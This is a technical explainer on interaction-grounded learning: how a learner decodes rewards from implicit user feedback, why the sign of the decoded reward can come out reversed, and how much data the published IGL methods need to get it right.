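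The learner chooses actions uniformly at random and applies the "twice the prior" rule from the last section, so it records a reward whenever the posterior of its action exceeds 0.5. Only the first action produces chirps and only the second produces buzzes, so the posterior of the action taken is 1 after either sound, and the learner records a reward each time. After silence, no action's posterior is above 0.43, so it records none.

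| Action | Chirp | Buzz | Silence | True average reward | Average recorded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Third or fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The learner settles on the second action and annoys the user in nine rounds out of ten. Good outcomes are rare when actions are chosen at random, as the method requires, but bad ones are about equally rare. The rule responds only to how heavily a reaction depends on the action, and strong reactions of both kinds depend on it heavily.

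The contrast with a baseline policy fails too. Always taking the first action raises the chirp rate from 20% to 80%, a contrast of 0.6, but always taking the second action raises the buzz rate from 22.5% to 90%, a larger contrast of 0.675.

Both methods fail because two values can't satisfy the independence assumption for this user. If "not good" covers both indifference and annoyance, then among the "not good" rounds, a buzz still indicates that the action was probably the second one. Grouping chirps and buzzes as "good" has the same problem. The assumption holds only when indifference, pleasure and annoyance each have their own value.

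AIhub gives the example of a dog that shakes with fear at a neighbour's lawnmower. The dog seldom shakes, so a learner that assumes only two reward values would mistake shaking for approval and try to cause more of it.

In a 2022 workshop paper, *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems*, Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues reproduced the failure in a simulation. Each simulated user had a fixed opinion of each item and responded with a like, a dislike, a click, a skip or nothing. When the users' opinions had only two values, the two-valued learner improved steadily. When indifference and dislike were separate values, it alternated between pleasing users and annoying them.

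### Six orderings

With three groups of reactions, there are 3! = 6 ways to assign the labels "satisfied", "indifferent" and "dissatisfied". The learner can rule out four of them if it knows that users are indifferent to more than half of randomly chosen items. By the last section's argument about disapproval, an indifferent reaction then never raises an action's posterior above twice its prior, so any reaction that does must come from a satisfied or dissatisfied user.

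In the example, this identifies silence as the indifferent reaction but leaves open whether chirps or buzzes mean satisfaction. The sign is still ambiguous for each user, as in the two-valued problem, but the assumption that good outcomes are rare no longer resolves it.

### A signal that never follows satisfaction

Maghakian and colleagues resolve the sign by having the designer name a "definitely negative" signal, such as a dislike button. It has to meet two conditions:

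- a satisfied user never gives the signal;
- a dissatisfied user sometimes gives it.

The signal of dissatisfaction need not be common, and its absence does not rule out dissatisfaction. This makes the task a case of learning from positive and unlabelled data. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) illustrates this setting with medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed. A patient without a diagnosis of diabetes may still have it. Here dissatisfaction corresponds to the disease, and the learner has to find the unsignalled cases among the strong reactions.

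The decoded reward has three cases:

- 0, if the posterior of the action is at most twice its prior;
- −1/α, if the posterior is more than twice the prior and the user gave the definitely negative signal;
- 1, if the posterior is more than twice the prior and the user did not give the signal.

The labelling rate α is the probability that a dissatisfied user gives the signal. Maghakian and colleagues assume α is the same for every user and item, and the designer has to choose its value.

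Suppose the machine also has a stop button. When a round annoys the user, they press it 20% of the time and buzz the other 80%. With α = 0.2, each press scores −5. Each buzz scores +1, because the learner hasn't yet identified a buzz as a complaint. The second action draws a press in 18% of rounds and a buzz in 72%, so the presses outweigh the buzzes and its average score is 0.18 · (−5) + 0.72 · 1 = −0.18. The first action still averages 0.8, so the learner now chooses correctly, even though it scores most complaints as praise.

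In the workshop paper's simulation, dissatisfied users pressed "dislike" 20% of the time and skipped the item otherwise. The three-valued learner soon served users well and never tried to maximise dissatisfaction. It learned more slowly when dislikes were less frequent, but eventually did well at every rate tested.

The formula overrates items that sometimes please and sometimes annoy the same user. If the designer has set α correctly, satisfaction scores 1 on average but dissatisfaction scores only −α. Suppose an action pleases the user a quarter of the time and annoys them the rest of the time. Its true average is −0.5, but with α = 0.2 its average score is 0.25 − 0.75 · 0.2 = 0.10, so the learner would prefer it to an action that the user ignores. This problem did not arise in the test because the simulated users had fixed opinions. The general weighting that Bekker and Davis describe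 would avoid the problem by scoring each press at 1 − 2/α, or −9 here, which makes dissatisfaction average exactly −1.

A "definitely positive" signal would work the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a 2025 paper on training chatbots, uses a heart emoji as its reward signal, partly on the grounds that the emoji's meaning is unambiguous.

### When the signal is wrong for some users

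People differ in how readily they complain. Maghakian and colleagues themselves cite a study in which men were more likely than women to leave dislikes on YouTube videos. A single labelling rate will then be too high for some users, and the formula tolerates little error in that direction. If the designer sets α = 0.2, the average score of a dissatisfied user depends on how often that user really presses the button:

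| Share of annoyances that lead to a press | Average score with −1/α | Average score with 1 − 2/α |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| 15% | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| 5% | +0.7 | +0.5 |

If a user presses the button after only 15% of annoyances, instead of the assumed 20%, the learner gives a positive score to items that user dislikes. The score becomes positive when the user's true rate falls below α/(1 + α), where α is the assumed rate. Here that threshold is about 17%. The learner would then keep showing annoying items to the users who complain least. A designer can guard against this by assuming a lower rate, but each complaint then counts for more, which steers the learner away from items that annoy people only occasionally.

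The designer can't determine the labelling rate from the log either. Suppose users press the button in 5% of all strong reactions. This could mean that a quarter of those reactions are negative and users report 20% of the negative ones, or that half are negative and users report 10%. Bekker and Davis list extra assumptions that would make it possible to determine the rate, such as knowing a set of examples that all belong to the labelled class. For a recommender, this could be a set of items that everyone shown them dislikes. The labelling rate would then be the share of those reactions that users report.

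The rate can vary between items as well as between people. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* points out that users are far more likely to react to some chatbot answers than to others, and concludes that standard methods assuming a constant rate do not apply.

Satisfied users may also press the button. With α = 0.2, if a user presses it after more than about 17% of the items they enjoy, those items will get a negative score and the learner will stop showing them. If a user presses it only when pleased, the learner will reverse every recommendation.

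A plausible signal of value can be misleading. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) uses Twitter's "See less often" button to infer whether people valued their notifications. Its model treats each notification as either valued or not, and assumes that nobody presses the button on one they value. In one version of the model, a click on a notification lowered the estimated probability that the person valued it from 0.5 to 0.32, and most other forms of engagement lowered it too. This happened because people often opened a notification before deciding that they wanted fewer like it, so clicks and complaints tended to occur together. Once the model allowed for this, a click raised the probability to 0.65. The paper also warns against using Twitter's "favourite" button as proof of value, since people press it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. The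 same caution applies to the chatbot's heart emoji.

### A test on Windows Spotlight

Maghakian and colleagues tested both learners on millions of interactions from an image recommender, which Microsoft Research identifies as Windows Spotlight. Users could click, like, dislike or do nothing. The baseline was the system already in use, a bandit learner with a reward that engineers had designed by hand. The results are lifts relative to the baseline, so 1 means the same amount of a signal and 1.1 means 10% more. Brackets show 95% intervals.

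| Learner | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued | 1.005 (0.926–1.091) | 0.949 (0.914–0.988) | 1.337 (1.141–1.557) |
| Three-valued | 1.067 (0.999–1.152) | 1.029 (0.985–1.054) | 1.072 (0.751–1.274) |

The two-valued learner received about a third more dislikes and 5% fewer likes than the baseline, as expected if it sometimes mistook dislikes for approval. The three-valued learner did not clearly differ from the baseline on any signal. Its interval for dislikes is wide, compatible with a 25% fall or a 27% rise. That interval also overlaps the two-valued learner's, so the evidence that the third value reduced dislikes is only suggestive.

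The paper describes the three-valued learner as equivalent to the hand-designed system. That is a fair reading, and equivalence is a good result for a learner without access to the hand-designed reward. According to Microsoft Research's summary, the learner outperforms the baseline, and according to AIhub's, it received fewer negative signals, but these figures support neither claim.

A second comparison, with data from other dates, favours the three-valued learner more clearly:

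| Learner | Clicks | Likes | Dislikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-valued | 1.010 (1.000–1.020) | 1.026 (1.006–1.049) | 0.918 (0.890–0.955) |
| Click-maximising | 0.979 (0.968–0.990) | 0.959 (0.935–0.977) | 1.311 (1.234–1.348) |

The paper describes these figures as lifts over the click-maximising policy, but that policy's own values would then all be 1, so the baseline is unclear. If both rows share a baseline, the three-valued learner drew about 30% fewer dislikes and slightly more clicks than the click-maximising policy, although it wasn't optimised for clicks.

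Neither comparison measured users' actual satisfaction. Dislikes are a particularly weak check on the three-valued learner, because the dislike button was presumably also its definitely negative signal. A learner that penalises dislikes should receive fewer of them, whether or not the many users who give no explicit feedback are happier. The workshop paper suggests judging such systems by long-term outcomes with an obvious meaning, such as whether people renew a subscription.

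### Simulated Facebook readers

The designers of a simulation know the true reward only because they choose it. Maghakian and colleagues used Facebook posts by five American news outlets from May to November 2016, with counts of comments, shares and emoji reactions. They treated each outlet's readers as one type of user. They used the counts and a numerical description of each outlet to label its readers' experience of each post as positive, neutral or negative. Simulated readers then reacted with fixed probabilities that depended on their type and this assumed experience.

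The three-valued learner treated the "angry" reaction as definitely negative. Its two competitors were bandit learners modelled on rewards Facebook had used, one maximising emoji reactions other than likes and the other maximising comments. The emoji learner maximised dissatisfaction among readers of CBS News and CNN. The comment learner worked for CBS readers but made readers of ABC News, Fox News and *The New York Times* unhappier. Only the three-valued learner served all five groups consistently well.

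This shows that a fixed reward can fail some groups badly when groups express themselves differently. It can't show that real Facebook readers would have been happier, because their satisfaction was assumed. Treating "angry" as a sign of dissatisfaction is also questionable for news, because a reader may be angry about a scandal and still be glad to have read about it.

### More than three values

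Maghakian and colleagues leave open whether more complex recommenders need more reward values, each of which would make the problem harder. On a five-point scale with a common neutral value, knowing that the other four are rarer would still leave 4! = 24 ways to order them. The "twice the prior" rule wouldn't help order them, because it detects that a reaction wasn't neutral but not how strong it was.

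The spacing of the values also matters. Widening or narrowing the gap between two values never changes which policy is best, but changing the relative gaps among three values can. Suppose one policy pleases users 50% of the time and annoys them 30% of the time, while another pleases them 10% of the time and never annoys them. Pleasure counts as 1 and a neutral reaction as 0. If annoyance counts as −1, the first policy averages 0.2 and the second 0.1, so the first is better. If annoyance counts as −2, the first policy averages −0.1 and the second is better. The designer cannot learn from a log of reactions how many pleasures make up for one annoyance.

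Zhang and colleagues proved regret guarantees in 2024 and extended them to longer interactions in 2026, but both results again assume a two-valued reward. Outside IGL, researchers studying graded satisfaction usually establish what the grades mean by asking people. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict, from users' behaviour, how they rated AI-written search summaries on a scale of 1 to 5. The users also ticked reasons for their ratings. One user spent 42.6 seconds on a summary about conference posters and ticked "Too Verbose", and the model correctly treated the long viewing time as a sign that the summary was too long. A rule that equates viewing time with interest would have wrongly counted it in the summary's favour.

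Explicit satisfaction signals such as these ratings are extremely sparse, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026), which also cites work that corrects for differences in who answers. Another option is to label what people write. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) uses written definitions to sort programmers' messages to an AI assistant into "satisfied", "unsatisfied" and "cannot judge". The "cannot judge" label differs from the indifference in Maghakian and colleagues' model, because a programmer who pastes in an error message without comment may be annoyed rather than indifferent.

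## How many observations does it take to get the sign right?

Each method so far identifies the correct assignment from unlimited data if a certain condition holds. But a learner with a few hundred rounds can only estimate the averages in that condition, and an estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold by chance. We return to two-valued rewards to work out how many rounds are needed to make such an error unlikely.

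### When only the sign is missing

Suppose the learner has a decoder that is perfect except that it may be reversed. The designer knows that a baseline policy takes the good action with probability p < 1/2. The learner runs the baseline for n rounds and applies the flip test, reversing the decoder if its average output is above 1/2.

The average of a correct decoder should be near p, so the test fails only if chance raises it by at least ½ − p. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often this happens. For the average of n independent values between 0 and 1,

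P(average − expected value ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Let γ be the margin ½ − p, and set t = γ. The test then gives the wrong answer with probability at most exp(−2nγ²). To keep this below δ, the learner needs

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2γ²).

A reversed decoder has an expected average of 1 − p, which is equally far above one half, so the same n is enough.

The table shows the number of rounds needed for a 1% chance of error. The last column uses the binomial distribution, which gives smaller numbers than Hoeffding's inequality because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any values between 0 and 1.

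| Baseline success rate | User's sounds | Margin | Rounds by Hoeffding | Rounds by the binomial distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Always accurate | 0.25 | 37 | 19 |
| 25% | 10% wrong, as in the running example | 0.20 | 58 | 31 |
| 45% | Always accurate | 0.05 | About 920 | About 540 |
| 49% | Always accurate | 0.01 | About 23,000 | About 13,500 |

Noise pulls the average towards one half. If the user makes the wrong sound equally often after good and bad actions, the margin is the decoder slope times (½ − p). The less consistent user from an earlier section chirps after 65% of good actions and 35% of bad ones, so the margin is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and the test needs 410 rounds.

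Greater certainty requires far fewer extra observations than a smaller margin does. With an accurate user and p = 0.25, lowering the chance of error from 1% to one in a million raises n only from 37 to 111. For the same reason, getting several signs right at once takes few extra observations per user. If ten such users each have their own code, 56 rounds per user keep the chance of any error below 1%.

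More data makes a wrong answer more likely if the test is unsound. The user who also chirps after half of all bad actions produces an average of 0.6 under random choice, so after 231 rounds the flip test has at least a 99% chance of reversing a correct decoder.

### Why no method can avoid the inverse square

Halving the margin quadruples the number of rounds. To see that this is unavoidable, consider a machine with two actions, and two worlds in which random choice pleases the user exactly 49% of the time:

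| | Chirp rate, first action | Chirp rate, second action | A chirp means | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 0.74 | 0.24 | Good | First |
| Second world | 0.76 | 0.26 | Bad | Second |

In both worlds, the better action pleases the user 74% of the time and the other action 24%. Random choice therefore earns 0.49 in both, so the designer's knowledge of that figure doesn't distinguish them. The learner can tell them apart only by a two-percentage-point difference in how often the user chirps.

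Suppose the two worlds start out equally likely. Each chirp after the first action multiplies the odds of the second world by 0.76/0.74, or about 1.03, and each buzz multiplies them by 0.24/0.26, or about 0.92. The resulting odds include all the evidence in the log about which world is real, so no method can do better than choosing the more likely world.

The log-odds move towards the true world by an average of about 0.0011 per round, with random fluctuations of about 0.047. Over n rounds, the movement adds up to about 0.0011 · n and the fluctuations to about 0.047 · √n. For a 1% chance of error, the total movement has to be about 2.3 times the total fluctuations, which takes around 10,000 rounds. The second action provides equally strong evidence, so the learner can't speed this up through its choice of action.

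For a margin γ, the movement per round is proportional to γ² and the fluctuation to γ, so the required n is proportional to 1/γ². The flip test needs about 13,500 rounds at this margin, which is close to the best possible.

### What a wrong sign costs

Too little data usually makes a learner somewhat worse. For example, it may confuse two good actions and lose the small difference in reward between them. But if the learner gets the sign wrong, it can choose the worst policy available.

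Suppose the baseline succeeds 45% of the time, the user's sounds are always accurate, and the learner runs the flip test after only 25 rounds. The test is then wrong about 31% of the time. If the learner goes on to find the best policy for its decoder, and if perfect and always-wrong policies both exist, it earns 1 per round in about 69% of runs and 0 in the rest, so no single run earns the average of about 0.69.

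Some of the small data sets in the 2022 tests of action-inclusive IGL probably show this effect. On one with 625 examples and three labels, Xie and colleagues report an average accuracy of 25.0%, compared with 85.8% when the learner observed its rewards. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The standard error over 20 trials was 6.6 points, so the accuracies had a standard deviation of about 30 points. One would expect such a wide spread if some trials had the right signs and others had one or more reversed, although poorly fitted decoders could also contribute.

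Whether a learner should wait for more data depends on how bad a reversal would be. In the running example, a learner that has found the one action with a different chirp rate could guess the sign by tossing a coin and earn 0.5 on average, twice what it would earn by choosing actions at random. If only the average mattered, it should stop random exploration immediately. The guarantees below require longer exploration because they must hold in nearly every run.

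### Learning the decoder at the same time

The learner usually has to find the decoder as well as its sign. The 2021 method finds both by choosing the policy-decoder pair with the largest estimated contrast, which is the gain in decoded return over the baseline. Xie and colleagues analyse this choice in their Theorem 1.

Let ε be a bound on the statistical error, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, every pair's estimated contrast is within ε of its true contrast. The argument has four steps.

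1. The chosen pair has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least that of the correct pair.
2. Each of these estimates can be off by ε, so the chosen pair's true contrast is at most 2ε below the correct pair's.
3. The 2021 identifiability assumption puts the correct pair's contrast at V(π_base) + η or more, while no reversed pair can exceed V(π_base).
4. If 2ε is less than η, the chosen pair therefore can't be reversed.

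Once the error is below η/2, the theorem also guarantees that the chosen policy's value is within 2ε/Δψ\* of the best, where Δψ\* is the slope of the best decoder. When the error is above η/2, the theorem guarantees nothing, because a reversed pair might have the highest estimate.

In the running example η is 0.35, so getting the sign right requires ε to be below 0.175. At that point the policy could still be up to 0.44 below the best. Guaranteeing a policy within 0.05 of the best requires an ε of 0.02, which takes roughly 77 times as much data as getting the sign right. With a baseline that succeeds nearly half the time, η could be much smaller, and getting the sign right could take more data than finding an acceptable policy.

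### Explore first, then exploit

Theorem 1 applies to a log that the learner already has. For a learner that collects its own data, Xie and colleagues propose an algorithm called Explore-Exploit Ground learning, or E2G. Stage i has three steps:

1. Take one action uniformly at random and add the round to the exploration log.
2. Find the policy and decoder with the largest estimated contrast on the whole exploration log.
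3. Use that policy for nᵢ rounds.

The designer sets nᵢ to zero during a warm-up, so the learner explores at random and does not yet act on its decoder. After that, nᵢ grows in proportion to the square root of i.

The length of the warm-up depends on how fast the error shrinks. To estimate a policy's return from uniformly random actions, the learner multiplies the decoder's output by K whenever the logged action matches the policy's choice, and by 0 otherwise. These values can differ by as much as K, so by Hoeffding's inequality the error after n exploration rounds is at most

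K · √(ι / (2n)).

The complexity term ι accounts for the number of pairs that the learner compares. For finite classes it is the logarithm of 2T times the number of policies times the number of decoders, divided by δ. Setting the error equal to η/2 and solving for n gives a warm-up of

2K²ι / η².

With K = 4, η = 0.35 and ι = 10, the warm-up lasts about 2,600 rounds. Random choice loses 0.75 per round, so the warm-up alone adds about 1,960 to the regret. The value of ι here is only illustrative. For four policies, four decoders, 10,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, ι would be about 17, and the warm-up would last about 4,500 rounds. Larger classes increase ι slowly, and with a million policy-decoder pairs it would be only about 28.

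The warm-up length in the paper's Lemma 5 includes ι, but the schedule in its main regret theorem omits it and gives 2K²/η². In the example, this shorter formula gives 261 rounds, after which the error bound is still about 0.55, too large for the argument above to rule out a reversed pair. The theorem's regret bound omits logarithmic factors by convention, but a schedule for running the algorithm has to include them.

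After the warm-up, E2G's regret grows in proportion to T^(2/3). At stage i, the policy's possible loss per round is proportional to 1/√i. The learner starts each stage with one exploration round and then uses the policy for about √i rounds, so each stage adds a roughly constant amount of regret. The first i stages take about i^(3/2) rounds, so T rounds contain about T^(2/3) stages. Running the learner eight times as long multiplies this part of the regret by four and halves the average loss per round. The bound is also inversely proportional to the best decoder's slope.

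The flip test needed only 58 rounds for the same user. The warm-up is longer because the learner has to compare many pairs at once, and because its estimates give some rounds four times their normal weight. The warm-up length is also sufficient but not necessary. The less consistent user doesn't satisfy the 2021 assumption, so the formula gives no warm-up length, but the learner would still find the correct pair with a long enough log.

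### Stopping when the data allow it

A designer seldom knows η in advance, because it depends on the best policy and the best decoder, which the learner has yet to find. Xie and colleagues therefore offer a check that uses the exploration log itself. The learner can end the warm-up as soon as its best estimated contrast exceeds

V(π_base) + K · √(ι / (2n)).

A reversed pair has a true contrast of at most V(π_base). When the error bound holds, its estimate can exceed V(π_base) by at most the second term, so any pair that passes has a decoder with a positive slope. The bound fails in a small share of runs.

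In the running example, the correct pair's contrast is 0.60. If the estimate is close to this value, the check passes once the error term falls below 0.35, which takes about 650 rounds when ι is 10. This is a quarter of the planned warm-up, which is longer because it allows for an estimate that is too low. Allowing for this doubles the error to be covered and so quadruples the number of rounds.

The check still requires an upper bound on the baseline's value. If the designer knows only that random choice succeeds at most 40% of the time, the threshold rises and the check takes about 2,000 rounds. If the bound is 60%, the check will probably never pass, because the threshold stays above 0.60.

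An incorrect bound is more dangerous than a loose one. In the mirror world, where random choice succeeds 75% of the time, a designer who wrongly assumes 25% will see the check pass after about 650 rounds and approve a decoder that interprets every good sound as bad and every bad sound as good. The check passes because it tests only whether the log is long enough under the designer's assumption, not whether the assumption is true.

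### The online digit test

Xie and colleagues also tested E2G as an online learner on the handwritten-digit task. It began with 4,000 rounds of random exploration, a number based on their regret theorem. In each of 6,000 further stages, it took one random action and then followed its current policy for √(i/1,000) steps, where i is the stage number, counting the first 4,000 rounds as stages. If we round this down to two or three steps per stage, the run lasted about 23,000 interactions, of which 10,000 were exploration.

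The 4,000 rounds fit the formula from Lemma 5 better than the one in the theorem. With ten actions, the baseline value is 0.1. If the best linear policy is right about 90% of the time and the decoder is nearly perfect, η is about 0.7. The Lemma 5 formula with ι = 10 then gives about 4,100 rounds, while the theorem's formula, which omits ι, gives about 400.

They compared E2G with a bandit learner that observed the rewards. They plotted the average over 16 runs but gave no number for the final accuracy. They took the result to show that E2G works online.

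The test shows little about how much data the contrast needs to find the sign, because the implementation didn't rely on the contrast alone. Xie and colleagues found that training easily ended at the reversed pair, the local maximum described earlier. Restarting training until the estimated contrast passed a threshold was one remedy, but it usually took too much data for an online learner. They therefore added a correction that reversed the decoder if it returned more than 0.5 for over half of the feedback images from the uniformly random rounds.

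This correction is a version of the flip test, and the digit task is an easy case for it. Random guesses are right a tenth of the time, so the margin is about 0.4. With a nearly perfect decoder, about 15 rounds would be enough to reduce the chance of getting the sign wrong to 1%. The 4,000 exploration rounds were useful mainly for learning to recognise the digits and the feedback images.

### One sign for each action

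Action-inclusive IGL fits a separate decoder for each action, so it has more to learn from the same log. If the decoders were already perfect except for their signs, and the user's sounds were wrong 10% of the time, it would take few extra rounds to get the signs right. Four flip tests with a combined error of 1% need 75 rounds each, or about 300 in total.

Learning the decoders as well is much more expensive. Xie and colleagues prove in the 2022 paper that all the signs are correct with high probability once the number of rounds is at least a constant times

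K³ · d / (min{γ · Δ_F, K · c_m})².

They don't give the constant, so the formula shows how the requirement grows but doesn't provide an actual number of rounds. Each term has a counterpart in the earlier calculations or a clear reason for being there:

| Term | Meaning | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| d | Complexity of the predictors and decoders | Plays the role of ι |
| γ | Distance from one half of the baseline's success rate when it takes the action | Halving it quadruples the data |
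| Δ_F | How differently the best predictor responds to contexts where the action is good and where it is bad | Halving it quadruples the data |
| c_m | Smallest share of rounds in which the baseline takes the action | Matters only if the baseline rarely takes it |

If random choice is the baseline, c_m is 1/K, so K · c_m is 1 and the other quantity in the minimum is always smaller. The bound then simplifies to K³ · d / (γ² · Δ_F²). The 2021 warm-up has no counterpart to Δ_F because that method doesn't need a predictor and decoder to agree. Because of Δ_F, the 2022 method can need far more data when contexts are only weakly informative. For example, reducing Δ_F from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the bound by 100.

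The required data grows with the number of actions as K³, compared with K² in the 2021 warm-up. One factor of K comes from each action appearing in only about 1/K of the log. The other two come from converting an error in the covariance into an error in the decoder slope. This conversion divides by p(1 − p), where p is now the share of contexts in which the action is good. The proof sets this product to (K − 1)/K², so the division multiplies the error by roughly K and the required data by K².

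That step assumes that each action is good in exactly 1/K of contexts, but choosing actions uniformly does not ensure this. If one of four actions is good in only 1% of contexts, its p(1 − p) is about 0.01, compared with 0.19 in the proof, and the same argument would require about 360 times as much data for that action.

### Bounds that leave out the sign

A proof that a method needs only a modest number of examples may not show that it gets the sign right. Hu and colleagues prove that the value of their mutual-information objective approaches its minimum as the log grows. But that objective gives a decoder and its opposite the same score, so the bound would still hold if every decoded reward were backwards. A separate test chooses between the two decoders, and the theorem doesn't include that test's error.

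In 2024, Zhang and colleagues proved that, when feedback depends on the user, two algorithms based on inverse kinematics have regret of order T^(2/3), the same rate as E2G. The first explores uniformly and then commits to one policy, while the second continues to adjust its choices. The second has no better rate in theory, mainly because both must explore uniformly for a while to learn the action predictor. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues proved a rate of T^(3/4) for interactions with several steps. Both proofs also have to control the errors from applying a threshold to estimated probabilities.

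## Why can a correct decoding rule fail on estimated probabilities?

When each user has their own code, Zhang and colleagues' 2024 rule sets the decoded reward to 1 if the posterior probability of the chosen action is at least θ/α, and to 0 otherwise. θ is a lower limit on the best action's chance of being good in any context, and α is an upper limit on the sum of all the actions' chances of being good. The rule never reports a false reward if the posteriors are exact. But a learner with a finite log can only estimate them, and a small error in an estimate can change a decoded reward from 1 to 0.

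### An estimate of 0.74

We can see this with the user who never makes the wrong sound. In one context, the first of four actions is good with probability 0.9 and each of the others with probability 0.1. If the designer knows these probabilities exactly, and so sets θ = 0.9 and α = 1.2, the threshold is 0.9/1.2 = 0.75, which is also the first action's posterior after approval.

With the true posterior, the learner counts every approval of the first action as a reward, but if its predictor returns 0.74 instead, it counts none. This error doesn't average out over many rounds, because a trained predictor returns the same 0.74 each time the user approves in this context. All four actions then have a decoded reward of 0, so a learner that breaks ties at random earns 0.3 per round here instead of a possible 0.9.

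A longer log may not help, because the estimate could improve to 0.749 and then 0.7499 and the learner would still decode every reward as 0. If estimates are as likely to be slightly low as slightly high, the learner loses all the rewards in about half of such contexts, however small the errors become.

The rule is fragile here because θ/α is the lowest posterior that the best action can have after approval, and the designer's figures are exact. Looser figures, such as θ = 0.8 and α = 1.5, would also satisfy the conditions, and their threshold of 0.53 would leave some margin for error. But a designer who doesn't know the true chances can't tell how large that margin is.

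The earlier "twice the prior" rule of Maghakian and colleagues has the same weakness in other contexts. With four actions, its threshold is 0.5, well below 0.75. But if the first action had a 0.51 chance of being good and the other three actions' chances added up to 0.49, the posterior after approval would be 0.51. An estimate of 0.49 would then fall below the threshold, and the rule would give no reward.

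### Replacing the step with a ramp

After disapproval, no action's true posterior can exceed 1/(K − α), which is 1/2.8 or about 0.357 in the example. After approval, the best action's posterior is at least θ/α, or 0.75. Let σ be half the width of the gap between these two values:

σ = ½ · (θ/α − 1/(K − α)) = ½ · (0.750 − 0.357) ≈ 0.196.

Zhang and colleagues replace the step with a ramp that rises over the upper half of this gap. For an estimated posterior v, the decoded reward is

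- 0, if v is below θ/α − σ;
- (v − (θ/α − σ)) / σ, if v is between θ/α − σ and θ/α;
- 1, if v is at least θ/α.

In the example the ramp starts at 0.554 and reaches 1 at 0.75. An estimate of 0.74 now gives a decoded reward of about 0.95:

| Estimated posterior | Step at 0.75 | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.74 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

With exact posteriors, the ramp keeps the step's two useful properties, which follow from the two limits above. Its output never exceeds the true reward, and it equals the true reward for the best action.

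1. If the reward is 0, every action's posterior is at most 1/(K − α). That value lies a distance σ below the start of the ramp, so the output is 0 for every action.
2. If the reward is 1, the output can't exceed it, because the ramp stops at 1. The best action's posterior is at least θ/α, so its output is exactly 1.

Both steps assume that someone who knew the user's code could read the reward from the feedback without error.

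### From prediction error to regret

The ramp lets Zhang and colleagues convert an error in the posterior into an error in the learner's choice of policy. Their first algorithm explores and then exploits. It has four steps:

1. **Fit the posterior.** The learner chooses actions uniformly for N rounds. It then fits a predictor by least squares, comparing the predicted probabilities in each round with a list that has 1 for the action taken and 0 for the others. Each candidate predictor comes from putting one reward function and one decoder into the posterior formula. If L is the logarithm of the number of such pairs divided by δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ the average squared error is of order L/N, and the average error is of order √(L/N).
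2. **Decode the feedback.** The ramp has slope 1/σ, so an error of e in the posterior changes the decoded reward by at most e/σ. In the example 1/σ is about 5, so an error of 0.01 costs at most about 0.05.
3. **Evaluate the policies.** The learner collects another N uniform rounds and estimates every policy's decoded return from them. Reweighting uniform choices to match a policy can multiply errors by K, so each estimate is accurate to within order (K/σ) · √(L/N).
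4. **Exploit.** The learner uses the policy with the highest estimate for all remaining rounds.

The chosen policy's value is within order (K/σ) · √(L/N) of the best policy's, because only estimation error can make the rule choose a worse policy. With exact posteriors, the best policy's decoded return equals its true return, and every other policy's decoded return is at most its own true return.

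The regret is at most the 2N exploration rounds plus T times this shortfall. A larger N raises the first part and lowers the second. They balance when N is (TK/σ)^(2/3) · L^(1/3), and the regret is then of the same order as N. With δ set to 1/T, L grows logarithmically with T, which gives the T^(2/3) rate mentioned in the last section.

The regret bound also depends on how rare good actions are. If three of twenty tags apply to each photo, σ is 0.137. If nine apply, the task still meets the conditions, but σ falls to 0.010 and the bound becomes about 5.7 times as large.

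### Continuing to learn after exploration

The second algorithm uses N uniform rounds to fit the predictor, but then continues to adjust its policy. It maintains a regression model that predicts the decoded reward of each action from the context. In each round it finds the action with the highest prediction and gives every other action the probability

1 / (K + γ · gap),

where the gap is how far that action's prediction falls below the highest one. The top action receives the remaining probability. This method, called inverse-gap weighting, tries an action less often the worse it looks.

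Suppose γ is 100. Early on, the model might predict 0.30 for the first action and 0.25 for each of the others. The learner then picks each of the others with probability 1/(4 + 5), or 11%, and the first with probability 67%. Once the predictions reach 0.9 for the first action and 0 for the others, it picks each of the others with probability 1/(4 + 90), about 1%, and the first with probability 97%. After each round, the learner decodes the feedback with the ramp and updates the regression model with the result.

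The regret bound for this algorithm has two terms. One is the usual regret of inverse-gap weighting with observed rewards, which grows like √T for a finite model class. The other comes from learning the decoder and grows like T^(2/3), so it dominates in long runs.

Its guarantee also assumes that the regression model's class contains a function that gives each action's average decoded reward, because the model learns from decoded rewards. In the example, the true averages are 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, while the decoded averages are 0.9, 0, 0 and 0. A class that contains a function giving the true averages in every context may not contain one giving the decoded averages. Zhang and colleagues call this assumption mild, which seems fair for a large neural network but less so for a small linear model.

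### Is the ramp necessary?

The step failed in the example because it was at the edge of the gap. Another remedy is to keep the step but move it to the gap's midpoint, 0.554. Zhang and colleagues don't analyse this, but we can check it for the explore-then-exploit algorithm using their bounds on the prediction error.

1. After disapproval, every true posterior is at least σ below the midpoint. The step reports a false reward only if the estimate is too high by σ or more.
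2. After approval, the best action's true posterior is at least σ above the midpoint. The step misses its reward only if the estimate is too low by more than σ.
3. By Markov's inequality, the chance that a non-negative quantity reaches a given level is at most its average divided by that level. The share of uniform rounds with an error of σ or more is therefore at most the average error divided by σ, which is of order (1/σ) · √(L/N).
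4. A policy may concentrate on the actions with the worst errors, which uniform choice takes only 1/K of the time. For any policy, the share of affected rounds is thus at most K times as large, or of order (K/σ) · √(L/N).

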